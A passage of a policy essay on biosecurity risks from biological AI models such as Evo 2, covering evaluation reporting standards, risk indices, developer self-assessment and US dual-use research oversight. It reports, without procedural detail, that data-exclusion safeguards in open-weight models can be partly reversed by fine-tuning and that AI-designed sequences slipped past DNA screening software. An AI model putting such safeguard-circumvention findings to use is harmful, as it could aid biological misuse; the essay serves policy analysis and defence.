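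Even a perfect STREAM score wouldn't show that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed test, as long as the report gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. The standard also depends on honest reporting. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars and would not have been stopped by a more detailed form.

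### Adapting the standard to biological AI models

Guidance written for chatbots doesn't always suit models that work with DNA or proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to mark which of its draft recommendations on misuse were especially relevant, or less applicable, to biological AI models. STREAM also needs to show which of its parts are more or less relevant to these models.

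For any model, readers need to know what misuse the developer considered, which version it tested, how many tests it ran, how uncertain the results are and what result would have stopped the release. A small team could report most of this in a page or two. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the reporting criteria can be met in a few sentences.

The grading criteria need the most rewriting because they are designed for written answers marked by a person or another AI model. A biological AI model returns scores or sequences, so the developer should instead explain which laboratory measurements it used as the correct answers. If software was used to evaluate the model's designs, the developer should report how well those evaluations match laboratory results.

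Human baselines are also less useful for biological AI models, because no expert can look at a long protein sequence and estimate the effect of every possible mutation. STREAM allows other comparisons if the developer explains them. The most informative is usually with the tools scientists already have, since a high score means little for misuse if free software from five years ago does equally well. Comparisons with random sequences, such as the one Evo 2's developers made, can show that a model has no useful ability, but not how much a capable model adds to existing tools.

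Further training matters more for elicitation than the wording of prompts. McCaslin and colleagues note that details of elicitation are particularly important for open models, because users are likely to keep improving them after release. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore report how the model performs after fine-tuning, or say that nobody has tested this.

Under STREAM, developers should also report which safeguards were active during a test. They can test a chatbot with its filters on and off, but they can't switch off data exclusion in a trained model. To measure its effect directly, they would have to train a second model on the full data, which would be expensive and would create the model that the exclusion was meant to prevent. Developers will usually have to rely on indirect comparisons and should explain the weaknesses of these comparisons.

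STREAM has no criterion for training data, although data exclusion is the main safeguard for some open biological models. Developers of such models should record which groups of organisms they excluded, how they identified those organisms' sequences and how they checked that none remained.

### What to keep out of the public record

Publishing a complete record could be dangerous. A detailed account of how someone could misuse a model, or of a test the model passed, might give an attacker ideas or point them to the most useful tool. Biosecurity specialists call these information hazards. They also worry about attention hazards, where publicity makes people interested in a threat they would otherwise have ignored.

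*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three levels by who should see it. The public should get the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and government agencies could also see full threat models, detailed methods and how testers enhanced the model's performance. Specific vulnerabilities and details of training data should stay with the developer and the few others who need them, although a developer may announce that it has excluded certain data.

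These tiers justify some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, but not all of them. The forum advises against publishing full details of elicitation, although many of the experts it consulted disagreed. But it recommends that developers publish an example question, with hazardous details removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the forum. The three reports came out within about three months of this advice, and none included an example question.

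The forum's advice suits biological AI models less well. It suggests that developers can disclose a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, but they cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Keeping training data private also makes data exclusion harder to verify, and outsiders can check it for Evo 2 only because its data are public. Readers can still judge the difficulty of a question about a laboratory procedure when the virus's name is redacted, but they learn nothing from a redacted DNA sequence. A developer could instead describe the type of task and the broad group of organisms.

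Some experts told the forum that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence should contain little that would help an attacker, and outsiders need it to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. Most safety claims about open biological models are of this kind, so the risk of helping attackers is often a weak reason for publishing nothing. When a test fails to confirm the claim, the forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than an overall level of risk.

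If developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, a reader can't tell whether a missing result was alarming or nobody ran the test. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. The developer then gets full credit for the withheld information. This works for a company that already has a relationship with such an institute, but a university group with a new protein model usually has no one to ask.

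## How outside evidence compares with developers' claims

A university group may have no third party to send its results to, but outsiders can still rate its model from what it publishes. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did this for dozens of tools in the Global Risk Index. The Index covers "AI-enabled biological tools", a slightly wider category than biological AI models because it also includes software for planning, simulating and automating experiments.

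### How the Global Risk Index rated tools

*Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation for the Asia Centre for Health Security, describes how the team selected tools. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and predicting pathogen properties. It then searched the scientific literature and asked experts for suggestions, finding 1,131 tools from 76 countries. From these it picked 57 that seemed to be at the frontier of their field, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and abilities that matter for misuse.

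The raters scored the 57 tools on those abilities, along with maturity and availability (roughly, how ready a tool is for use and how easily people can get it). A composite score then put each tool in one of three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools had functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

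Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites this figure as a sign that malicious actors could obtain such tools. With only 13 tools, a different decision about one of them would change the share by about eight percentage points. The scoring method may also have raised the share. If availability increases a tool's score, open tools are more likely to be rated Red than restricted tools with the same abilities.

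Another result from the Index avoids this problem. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the raters found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was. If developers generally restricted access to their riskier tools, the raters should have found those tools less accessible. With only 57 tools, they could easily have missed a weak relationship, but they would probably have found a strong one.

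The team gave a Red rating to 23% of the 57 tools it scored, but that figure can't be applied to biological tools in general. The team chose those 57 because they looked advanced, and it didn't score the remaining thousand or so. Most of those may be harmless, but the Index provides no estimate.

By one account, protein engineering had more tools that needed immediate action than any other category, though that may partly reflect how many protein tools the raters looked at. The finding is still a reason not to treat a whole category as safe just because most of its uses are medical.

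### Unnamed tools, rated on paper

The Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate precaution, since a list of the most worrying tools could guide misuse. They also withheld tool names in their own work.

The precaution makes the Index much less useful for checking developers' claims. A reader can't find out whether Evo 2 was among the 57, or compare a Red rating with the safety statement of the team that built the tool. The published results also don't show whether some Red tools came with careful risk assessments that the raters found unconvincing or whether none had an assessment at all, which would be very different problems.

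The raters also seem to have read about the tools rather than tested them. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose "key tools for deeper assessment", such as interactive or computational assessment. That would be an odd next step if the raters had already run the tools.

Reading about a tool is quicker than testing it, and it lets one team of raters apply the same questions to very different kinds of software. But most of the available material comes from the developers, so even independent raters depend on them for much of their evidence. Developers who advertise their results may get a higher score for capability than more modest developers with an equally capable tool, and neither score will reflect an ability that the developers never looked for.

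A Red rating is best understood as a reason to test a tool. Neither a Red rating nor a rating of "no immediate action" establishes whether a tool could help someone cause harm.

### The observatory that follows the Index

Such an index also goes out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously.

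The observatory will eventually search the web for new tools automatically. A language model specialised in the field will do an initial screening based on the tools' technical descriptions, and experts will then review those that seem most important. The public will be able to see summaries and charts, while trusted government users will get detailed assessments and early warnings.

This should help with outdated assessments, and it gives governments information that the Index withheld from the public. It may not improve the evidence, because the screening still starts from technical descriptions. The public part also may not let readers check a particular developer's claim.

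RAND's risk-scoring tool for developers is part of the same project. Developers enter a model's characteristics and how they plan to release it, and the tool gives them a risk estimate and points them to voluntary safeguards. RAND calls the result a self-assessment and stresses that the tool is not a safety certificate.

### Evo 2 as released and as others may change it

Evo 2 is easier to compare with outside evidence because its developers made specific claims and other scientists have since studied the model. Brixi and colleagues reported that excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data made it perform poorly on viruses that infect humans. According to the review by Chan and colleagues, independent researchers later found that people can partly reverse data exclusion once a model's weights are public.

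The developers' results and the outside finding can both be true, because the developers tested the model as they released it, while the outside finding concerns how a model can change after release. Evo 2 may be close to useless for predicting or designing human viruses when first downloaded, but more useful after the user has modified it.

In judging the risk of misuse, what a model can do after others modify it matters more than what the tested version can do. Someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to keep to the version the developers tested. Testing that version covers most of what people can do with a model on the developer's server, but much less of what they can do with open weights.

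Brixi and colleagues had warned in the preprint about further training, so outsiders have confirmed a weakness the developers had already identified. The outside evidence conflicts more with the Arc Institute announcement, because a layperson would probably take what the team had "ensured" as a lasting property of Evo 2.

Data exclusion still puts an extra obstacle in the way of misuse, and some people will lack the skill or patience to get past it. A partial reversal also leaves open whether the altered model would be of practical help in causing harm, which depends on how it compares with the other tools available. NTI reports that, on specific tasks, purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many tasks. An altered Evo 2 might therefore add little, but the greater risk may then lie with specialised tools, and most of the tools that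 the Index rated Red are fully open.

Brixi and colleagues attributed Evo 2's failure on the proteins of human viruses to the data excluded from its training, and its good results on other proteins support them. But NTI also reports that biological foundation models struggled to generalise in new evaluations, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. If models of this kind tend to do badly on viral mutations anyway, the missing data may not explain all of Evo 2's failure.

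How well leaving the most dangerous viruses out of a model's training data works depends on how far the model can apply what it learns from other organisms to those viruses. Biological sequences share a common ancestry, so a pattern in one group may also appear in a related one. If little carries over, the exclusion removes most of the relevant ability and does little harm to other research. If a lot carries over, a model might acquire some of that ability without having seen those viruses, and developers would have to exclude far more data to get the same protection. Few published experiments have tried to measure how much carries over to dangerous pathogens.

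Outside evidence can also make a model look less capable than its developers suggest. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which DNA generated by Evo 2 did not adequately preserve important features of natural genomes, such as their long-range organisation and the elements that regulate genes. Evo 2 can generate very long sequences, as its developers claim, but these may not function as genomes even if they resemble them in some respects.

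### What the bacteriophage study adds

Evo 2's own developers provided the most striking evidence of what an altered version of the model can do. In their bacteriophage study, 16 of 285 designs worked. *Science* published the study in August 2026 with a commentary by Inglesby and Hanke.

Fewer than 6% of the designs worked, but each success was a complete virus whose parts had to function together. Chan and colleagues call this "an important transition" from generating separate molecular components to designing viable biological systems. They also distinguish several steps between predicting what a molecule does and generating an organism with hazardous properties. The bacteriophage study got well along that path by producing a viable virus, but not one hazardous to people. A dangerous pathogen would need several further traits, and no published study has shown a new AI-designed human pathogen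 that works in the laboratory.

Scientists disagree on how new the viruses are. Chan and colleagues describe their sequences as substantially novel, but they also cite Black and colleagues, who found that Evo 2's working phages are evolutionarily close to known ones. Both descriptions can be true if the designs differ from known phages in many details but keep the same general plan. Limited novelty doesn't remove the safety concern, as Chan and colleagues point out, because a virus can be harmful without being very different from its relatives.

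Evo 2's developers could have foreseen the general outline of the study when they released the model, because they had kept bacteriophages in the training data and presented the model as able to generate DNA on the scale of whole genomes. But their biosecurity tests before release concerned viruses they had excluded from the data. None of those tests measured whether the model could help make a working virus of any kind, which only laboratory work could show.

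Before releasing an open model, a developer can list plausible uses but can't say with much confidence which ones will succeed, especially after fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, a surprising result can only inform decisions about later models.

The researchers came from the group that built Evo 2, so the study is not an external evaluation. They knew the model unusually well and had a laboratory to test the designs, and another team might have taken longer or failed. But they were looking for a beneficial use, so their success is little evidence of what someone with other aims would try. The developers also benefit when their model turns out to be powerful, which is one reason independent work on the novelty of the phages is valuable.

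The host of RAND's podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the result "yet another powerful warning sign", while making clear that the viruses infect bacteria, not humans. That seems fair if the warning is about where the technology is heading. The study is much weaker evidence about human viruses, for which Evo 2 lacked the data.

### The case for thinking the risk is small

Some researchers doubt that the evidence justifies so much concern. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on two ways AI might increase biological risk. General-purpose models might give people information and help them plan, and biological tools might help them design harmful agents. They concluded that the studies were few, often speculative and weak in method, and that neither type of AI posed an immediate risk at the time.

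Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which someone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm. The tools also had clear shortcomings in their intended scientific uses. Drug designers, for example, found that AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than experimental ones for calculating how a drug would bind. A tool that often falls short for experts trying to make medicines is unlikely to be a dependable guide for making weapons. Peppin and colleagues also expected progress to be uneven, because good biological data are expensive to produce and often private.

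Peppin and colleagues put most weight on laboratory work, where an attacker would also need tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions. Creating a new pathogen would require a well-resourced team with deep expertise in several technologies. Peppin and colleagues therefore think the risk from biological tools is mainly limited to states and other sophisticated users. They want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to harm, and to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

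The argument that biological tools are too unreliable to matter has weakened the most since Peppin and colleagues published their review in December 2024, before Evo 2 existed. A fine-tuned version of Evo 2 has since helped design complete working viruses, and designers have reported high success rates for some simpler molecules. Chan and colleagues mention one family of models whose antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like chains that kill microbes, showed activity in 97% of tests. These successes involved useful products and don't show that harmful designs would work as well.

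The argument about the laboratory has held up better, although the best experiments concern general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete them, although it helped a little with intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI thus seems to help much more before the physical work begins than during it.

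Even this is disputed. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, critics overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and such studies understate the risk. The models in the laboratory study are also more than a year old, and novices are not the most likely users of a biological AI model. For a state programme that already has specialists and laboratories, the relative benefit may be small, but Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a group has everything else it needs.

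Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the risk of biological harm from AI "would be irresponsible", though they described it as a future risk rather than an immediate threat. They also recommended that researchers pay more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. Their scepticism is about the quality of the evidence and would support more testing of biological AI models.

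For open weights, the difference between present and future risk also matters less than it sounds. A model could be harmless on its own at release but more useful for misuse a few years later, once laboratories are more automated or other tools have improved. Alternatively, better tools may be so widely available by then that the old model adds nothing.

### Combining models with AI agents

AI agents, general-purpose models that plan a task and carry it out with other software, could change the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects that scientists will soon send their questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

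Zakaria argues that a biological tool's risk "fundamentally changes" when the tool is connected to a general-purpose model or built into a system that automates repeated rounds of design. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also focuses on tools for design, engineering and planning experiments, especially where agents use them, and less on tools that only classify or interpret data.

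Developers' tests cover even less of what people may do with a model when it is combined with an AI agent. Unlike fine-tuning, an agent can change how much a person gets out of the model without changing the model itself. Even if Evo 2's developers had tested every ability of the released model, they might still not have known how useful it would be to an agent that appeared a year later. Laboratory work remains a barrier, however, except where the agent can control automated equipment.

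### Why the dispute is hard to settle

The two sides disagree partly because few people have measured the security-relevant capabilities of biological AI models. The details in Epoch AI's database, such as size and form of release, don't show what a model enables people to do. Size is a particularly poor guide, because larger biological models don't consistently perform better than smaller ones. General-purpose models have been studied much more, including through tests on virology problems and experiments with human participants.

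Without direct measurements, people have to argue from indirect evidence. Those who are worried cite impressive designs and the number of open tools, while sceptics cite the lack of known misuse and the difficulty of laboratory work. None of this evidence shows how much a particular model would help a capable group with a particular step.

Better measurements could support quite different policies. If biological AI models added little to existing methods, effort might be better spent on controlling DNA synthesis and laboratory materials. If a few types of model added a lot, developers and governments could concentrate only on those. General-purpose models might also learn to work with biological sequences directly, which would make specialised models matter less. Some of the necessary tests could produce dangerous knowledge, so researchers may need to use harmless organisms instead.

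### Where outside raters can go wrong

Outsiders also make mistakes, sometimes about the safeguards they examine. Chan and colleagues write that Evo 2's training data were designed to exclude viruses known to infect humans. The developers actually excluded viruses that infect any eukaryote, so someone who relied on this description would think they had done less than they did. Chan and colleagues also put the number of tools identified in the Global Risk Index at 1,107, while Zakaria gives 1,131. This difference hardly matters and may come from different versions of the list.

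Catalogues can miss important models. Manlangit and colleagues searched Epoch AI's data for protein engineering models and found that ProteinMPNN, a widely used design tool, was absent. ESM-2 and ESM3 were listed under "general purpose", so a search by category missed them. The observatory's automated searches could also miss a tool with an unusual description, and the experts who would recognise its importance might then never see it.

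Outside tests can exaggerate a risk if they lack a proper comparison. Peppin and colleagues criticise an early study in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. When later studies added one, the groups with chatbots did not do significantly better. Peppin and colleagues also found that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the studies they reviewed, so a weakness in its approach could have affected several results.

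Outsiders may also have their own interests. Organisations that work on biosecurity get funding and attention partly because people take the threat seriously. Several employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which would benefit from lighter regulation, co-wrote the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. These interests don't make the work wrong, but an evaluator who is independent of one developer isn't necessarily neutral about the risk.

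### Claims and evidence compared

| Developer's claim | Outside evidence | Do they conflict? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 performs poorly on viruses that infect humans | Independent researchers found that people can partly reverse data exclusion once weights are public | No | The claim describes the model as released, and the finding concerns what people can do with a model afterwards |
| Arc Institute "ensured" that Evo 2 would not return productive answers about certain pathogens | The same finding on data exclusion | Yes, if the claim is about lasting protection | The announcement did not mention that users can change the model |
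| Leaving out viral data caused Evo 2's poor results on human viruses | NTI reports that biological foundation models generally struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations | Partly | The exclusion probably contributed, but some of the failure may have other causes |
| Evo 2 can generate DNA on the scale of whole genomes | Studies cited by Chan and colleagues found that its sequences lack important features of natural genomes | Partly | A sequence can be as long as a genome without working like one |
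| Fine-tuned models designed 16 working bacteriophages | Black and colleagues found that Evo 2's working phages stay close to known ones | No | The dispute is over how new the viruses are, not whether they work |
| Some developers state that their models carry no high risk of misuse | The Global Risk Index rated 13 of 57 tools Red | Unknown | The Index doesn't name the tools, so readers can't match ratings to claims |

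## Why self-assessment errs, and what it does well

Outside raters make mistakes and have their own interests, so self-assessment isn't unreliable just because developers do it. The case against relying on it has six separate premises, which are easy to confuse. Some imply that developers are biased, and play down a risk or care too little about it because they would lose something by taking it seriously. Others imply only that developers are ignorant, and would judge correctly if they knew more. Training can correct ignorance but not bias, and an independent reviewer may not share the developer's bias but may know just as little.

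| Premise | Error it predicts | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers gain from release | Bias | A decision-maker who doesn't gain |
| Universities reward open publication | Bias | Career credit for restricted releases |
| Few model builders are biosecurity experts | Ignorance | Training, expert advice and ready-made tests |
| No agreed threshold says when a risk is too high | Ignorance, which leaves room for bias | Common thresholds, fixed before testing |
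| The harm would fall on others | Bias | Penalties, or a say for the people exposed |
| Later users change the model | Ignorance | Tests of altered versions, or limits on access |

### What developers gain

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), which Evo 2's developers cited, argues that voluntary risk assessment won't be enough because academics feel pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and no standard methods exist. Of these reasons, only the pressure to publish is a reason to expect bias.

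The best test for bias would compare developers' ratings of their own models with independent ratings of the same models. The Global Risk Index doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't name the tools it covers, so the evidence is indirect and comes from laboratory research. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reviewed a decade of efforts to identify dangerous work in the life sciences and found that people debating the issue usually took the benefits of research for granted but wanted evidence for the risks. A developer who reasons this way can be honest and still nearly always decide to publish.

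Some researchers limit their work because of security concerns, even when they could gain from publishing it. Rappert cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science interested in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research in some way because they worried it might help bioterrorists. Only 16% completed the survey in full, so the true share could be quite different.

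### What universities reward

Promotion and tenure committees reward publications, open code and open weights, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on such committees. It took years to persuade them to value software at all, and the author expects most of them not to see a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution. A laboratory that restricts access also has to pay to keep a server running. The author therefore doubts that managed access will take hold in the academic groups that build most of the newest models.

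This is one person's experience, but it fits what developers told Carter and Butchello about journals and funders. It also suggests that the bias may enter after the risk assessment. A researcher could judge a model's risk accurately and still publish the weights, because a restricted release would cost money and earn little credit. An outside check on the assessment alone wouldn't change that decision.

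Journals have done little to catch what self-assessment misses. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey from more than a decade ago in which Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that responded, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor seemed to think "dual use" referred to using two different methods of peer review.

### What developers don't know

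According to Rappert, many studies have found that relatively few practising scientists are aware of how others could misuse their work. Scientists also tend to know little about what potential attackers want or can do. But he reports the same criticism of university biosafety committees, so a developer who asks one for help may not get much.

For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed biosafety and biosecurity professionals in the United States. Of those who described how they divided their time, about 70% spent at least three-quarters of it on biosafety, which mainly aims to prevent accidents. Fewer than one in ten spent that much on biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft and misuse.

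Specialists in dual-use research don't solve the problem either, because they disagree with each other about risk. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition. Participants read several pages of background on each project, answered questions adapted from a US government guide and then rated the risk from 1 to 5. For some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five scores. The experts also disagreed about how the teams should reduce the risk.

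The experts' general views differed just as widely. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could count as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. These estimates averaged 46%, almost the same as the students' 48%.

The experts reviewed other people's past projects, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the spread. The study was small, with 8 to 11 experts per project, and the researchers chose projects they expected people to disagree about. The experts also worked alone, whereas institutions usually review such projects in groups. Discussion might bring a group to agreement, but Greene and colleagues point out that groups at different institutions could still reach different conclusions if they were drawn from such a varied pool.

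More expertise won't be enough without a threshold for when a risk is too high. Two honest, well-informed developers could make opposite decisions from the same test results. The lack of a threshold also makes bias easier, because a developer can adopt whatever standard its model meets. Bloomfield and colleagues want thresholds set in advance, for example as the share of steps in a harmless laboratory procedure that an AI system can complete by itself. Independent evaluators would need such thresholds as much as developers do.

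Even an honest, expert developer cannot fully account for changes that others make after release. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists had partly undone its data exclusion, though not with dangerous viruses. An outside evaluator who examined only the original model would have missed this too.

### Who would bear the harm

If someone used a published model to cause an epidemic, the model's developers would bear only a tiny part of the harm. They might lose their reputations, but only if investigators could trace the attack to the model. Even a developer who knew the exact risk might therefore accept more risk than the public would. This is the hardest of the six premises for defenders of self-assessment to answer, because giving developers better information about the risk wouldn't solve the problem.

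However, handing the decision to security officials could replace one bias with another. Rappert quotes the ethicists Buchanan and Kelley, who describe a debate between scientists who fear limits on their work and officials who fear an attack they could have prevented. Officials are likely to get the blame for an attack, but not for a vaccine that arrives late or never.

### What developers are best placed to do

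The US government has long given a practical reason for letting institutions oversee their own research. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, states that institutions are "most familiar with the life sciences research conducted in their facilities". Developers are likewise most familiar with their own models. Evo 2's developers, for example, knew what was in the training data and which tests the model was likely to fail.

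Developers know their models well, but they may not know how someone could misuse them. An outside reviewer can ask the developer for information about the model, while a developer who has never thought about weapons programmes may not know what to ask. Developers' familiarity with their models is therefore a better reason to have them contribute to every assessment than to let them decide alone.

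Developers can also leave data out before training starts, or decide against building a model that nobody else knows about. Outsiders can't do either unless they have access to a project from the beginning. But few developers have documented a risk assessment, which suggests that they rarely use this opportunity and weakens this argument for self-assessment.

Developers can also change their practices faster than governments change rules. A US advisory board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, and by late 2011 the board was still waiting for an official response. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) announced a new policy would be ready within 120 days, but the government took 14 months. A developer could have trained, tested and released several models in that time.

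Developers lose most of this flexibility once they publish a model's weights, so speed is a much stronger argument for self-assessment when the model stays on the developer's servers.

### The cost of reviewing everything

Mandatory review could burden many harmless projects. Rappert reports that editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 submitted manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. Rappert also reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. If dangerous models are similarly rare, nearly all the effort of a general review would go into projects that don't need review.

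The people who would do the work are already short of money and guidance. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the aims of a new US policy on dual-use research but called its language vague and complained that it added administrative work without funding. Some said they didn't know how to apply it. They also worried that institutions would interpret the same rules very differently.

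Bloomfield and colleagues would avoid most of this burden by requiring review only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and biological data, or on especially sensitive data that few people have. Officials would favour openness by default and rely on automated tests where they could. This addresses the worry about thousands of harmless projects well, but it does less to address the risk from small models that specialise in something dangerous without using unusual data or much computing power.

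The low counts also come from the kind of screening that critics distrust. If editors and authors don't recognise dangerous work, they will report very little of it, no matter how much exists.

### Restraint among scientists

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work when no law required it. In late 2011, two groups submitted papers on how a bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. A US government advisory board recommended publishing the papers without certain details, and during the debate that followed, 40 flu researchers began a moratorium that lasted a year. In 2013, researchers who had identified a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because there was no effective treatment. They first consulted federal agencies and got the journal's agreement.

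Both groups of scientists gave up something that mattered to their careers. But the flu researchers had already done the experiments, and they stopped amid intense public controversy. The advisory board then reversed its recommendation, with a 12 to 6 vote on one of the papers. One member complained in a leaked letter that colleagues had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation more than weighing the risks and benefits. Independent reviewers can therefore have biases too.

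The botulinum case more closely resembles publishing a paper about a model without releasing its weights. The researchers decided what to withhold before publication, and readers could still learn about the discovery. They also knew exactly which piece of information was dangerous, which the developer of a model that works across many organisms usually doesn't know.

### Dual-use research review in the United States

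After the flu controversy, the US government issued a policy in 2012 for agencies that fund research, and another in 2014 for the institutions that carry it out. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that both would have covered the disputed flu experiments. Institutions had to check whether work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins fell into one of seven categories of concern.

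Rappert reports one of the few measured results. In early 2012, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 785 projects that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins. Ten were labelled dual-use research of concern. All ten were among the 381 projects NIH funded at other institutions, and none were among the 404 in its own laboratories. The projects may have differed in ways that explain this, but we would also expect this result if people judge their own work more leniently.

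A low count can't show whether reviewers were right. Rappert suggests several reasons they found so little. They looked at one experiment or paper at a time, and each added only a little to what scientists already knew. They had procedures for handling risks and benefits but no method for measuring them. They also learned little from past decisions, because hardly anyone collected the results.

Developers of biological AI models can easily make the first of these mistakes. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than those already available, so each developer can reasonably conclude that one more release changes little. Nobody then assesses the combined effect of all the releases.

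The professionals whom Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed gave the dual-use policy an average of 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk. Yet 52% of the academic respondents who answered the question said their institutions also reviewed experiments that the policy didn't cover. Staffing seemed to matter, as only 20% of respondents at institutions with a single biosafety or biosecurity specialist reported such reviews, compared with 56% at those with five or more. Academic respondents rated financial support for dual-use oversight at 2.13 out of 5, and support for a separate, legally required programme on dangerous pathogens at 2.87. Self-regulation thus worked better where an institution had people to do it, and legal duties seem to have attracted more money than grant conditions.

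In 2024 the U.S. government issued a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. President Trump cancelled it that month, and the White House criticised it for relying on "self-reporting". According to Reason (2025), the deadlines for new restrictions had passed by September without a replacement. The government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026.

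The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of several listed ways and could seriously harm society. Researchers still assess their own projects first. Before applying for funding, they must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and their institution must confirm the answer. An independent body then reviews projects that might meet the definition. It may also randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. Researchers who deliberately give a false answer can lose federal funding for up to five years.

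Random audits address the main weakness of the earlier figures because they can show how often researchers wrongly report no concerns. But the independent body may audit far fewer than 25%, and there is no compliance record yet. The government gave itself until mid-October 2026 to set up the body and until January 2027 for agencies to put the policy into their grants. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

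This precedent is the closest to a university laboratory publishing a model, since the same institutions and funders are often involved. But the new policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the government's plan for a group to monitor AI in biology. The timing also differs, because a funder can stop a risky experiment while it is under way and an audit can catch a false statement months later, but an audit of open weights would have to come before release to prevent anything.

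### DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and many began screening their orders voluntarily. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that no country legally required screening. The White House had recently told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, but this rule didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025, the White House dismissed that arrangement too as self-reporting and ordered a revision. There are also proposals to make screening mandatory.

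An outside check in 2025 showed both the weakness and the strength of the voluntary system. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that some sequences of concern could get past the screening software companies use. The software's makers worked with the researchers to update their products, which improved detection but didn't make it complete.

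The companies could respond because they handle every order. They can apply a better filter to the next order, and customers who care about safety can favour companies that screen, as the signatories of the 2024 biodesign commitments promised to do. The system fails when a company doesn't screen at all. That company saves money and can serve customers whom others turn away, so the companies that screen bear the cost while a determined buyer can still order from one that doesn't.

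A developer who offers a model only through a server is in much the same position as a synthesis company, but a university laboratory that publishes weights is not. The laboratory does share the synthesis company's problem of careless competitors, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model.

### AI companies' pledges

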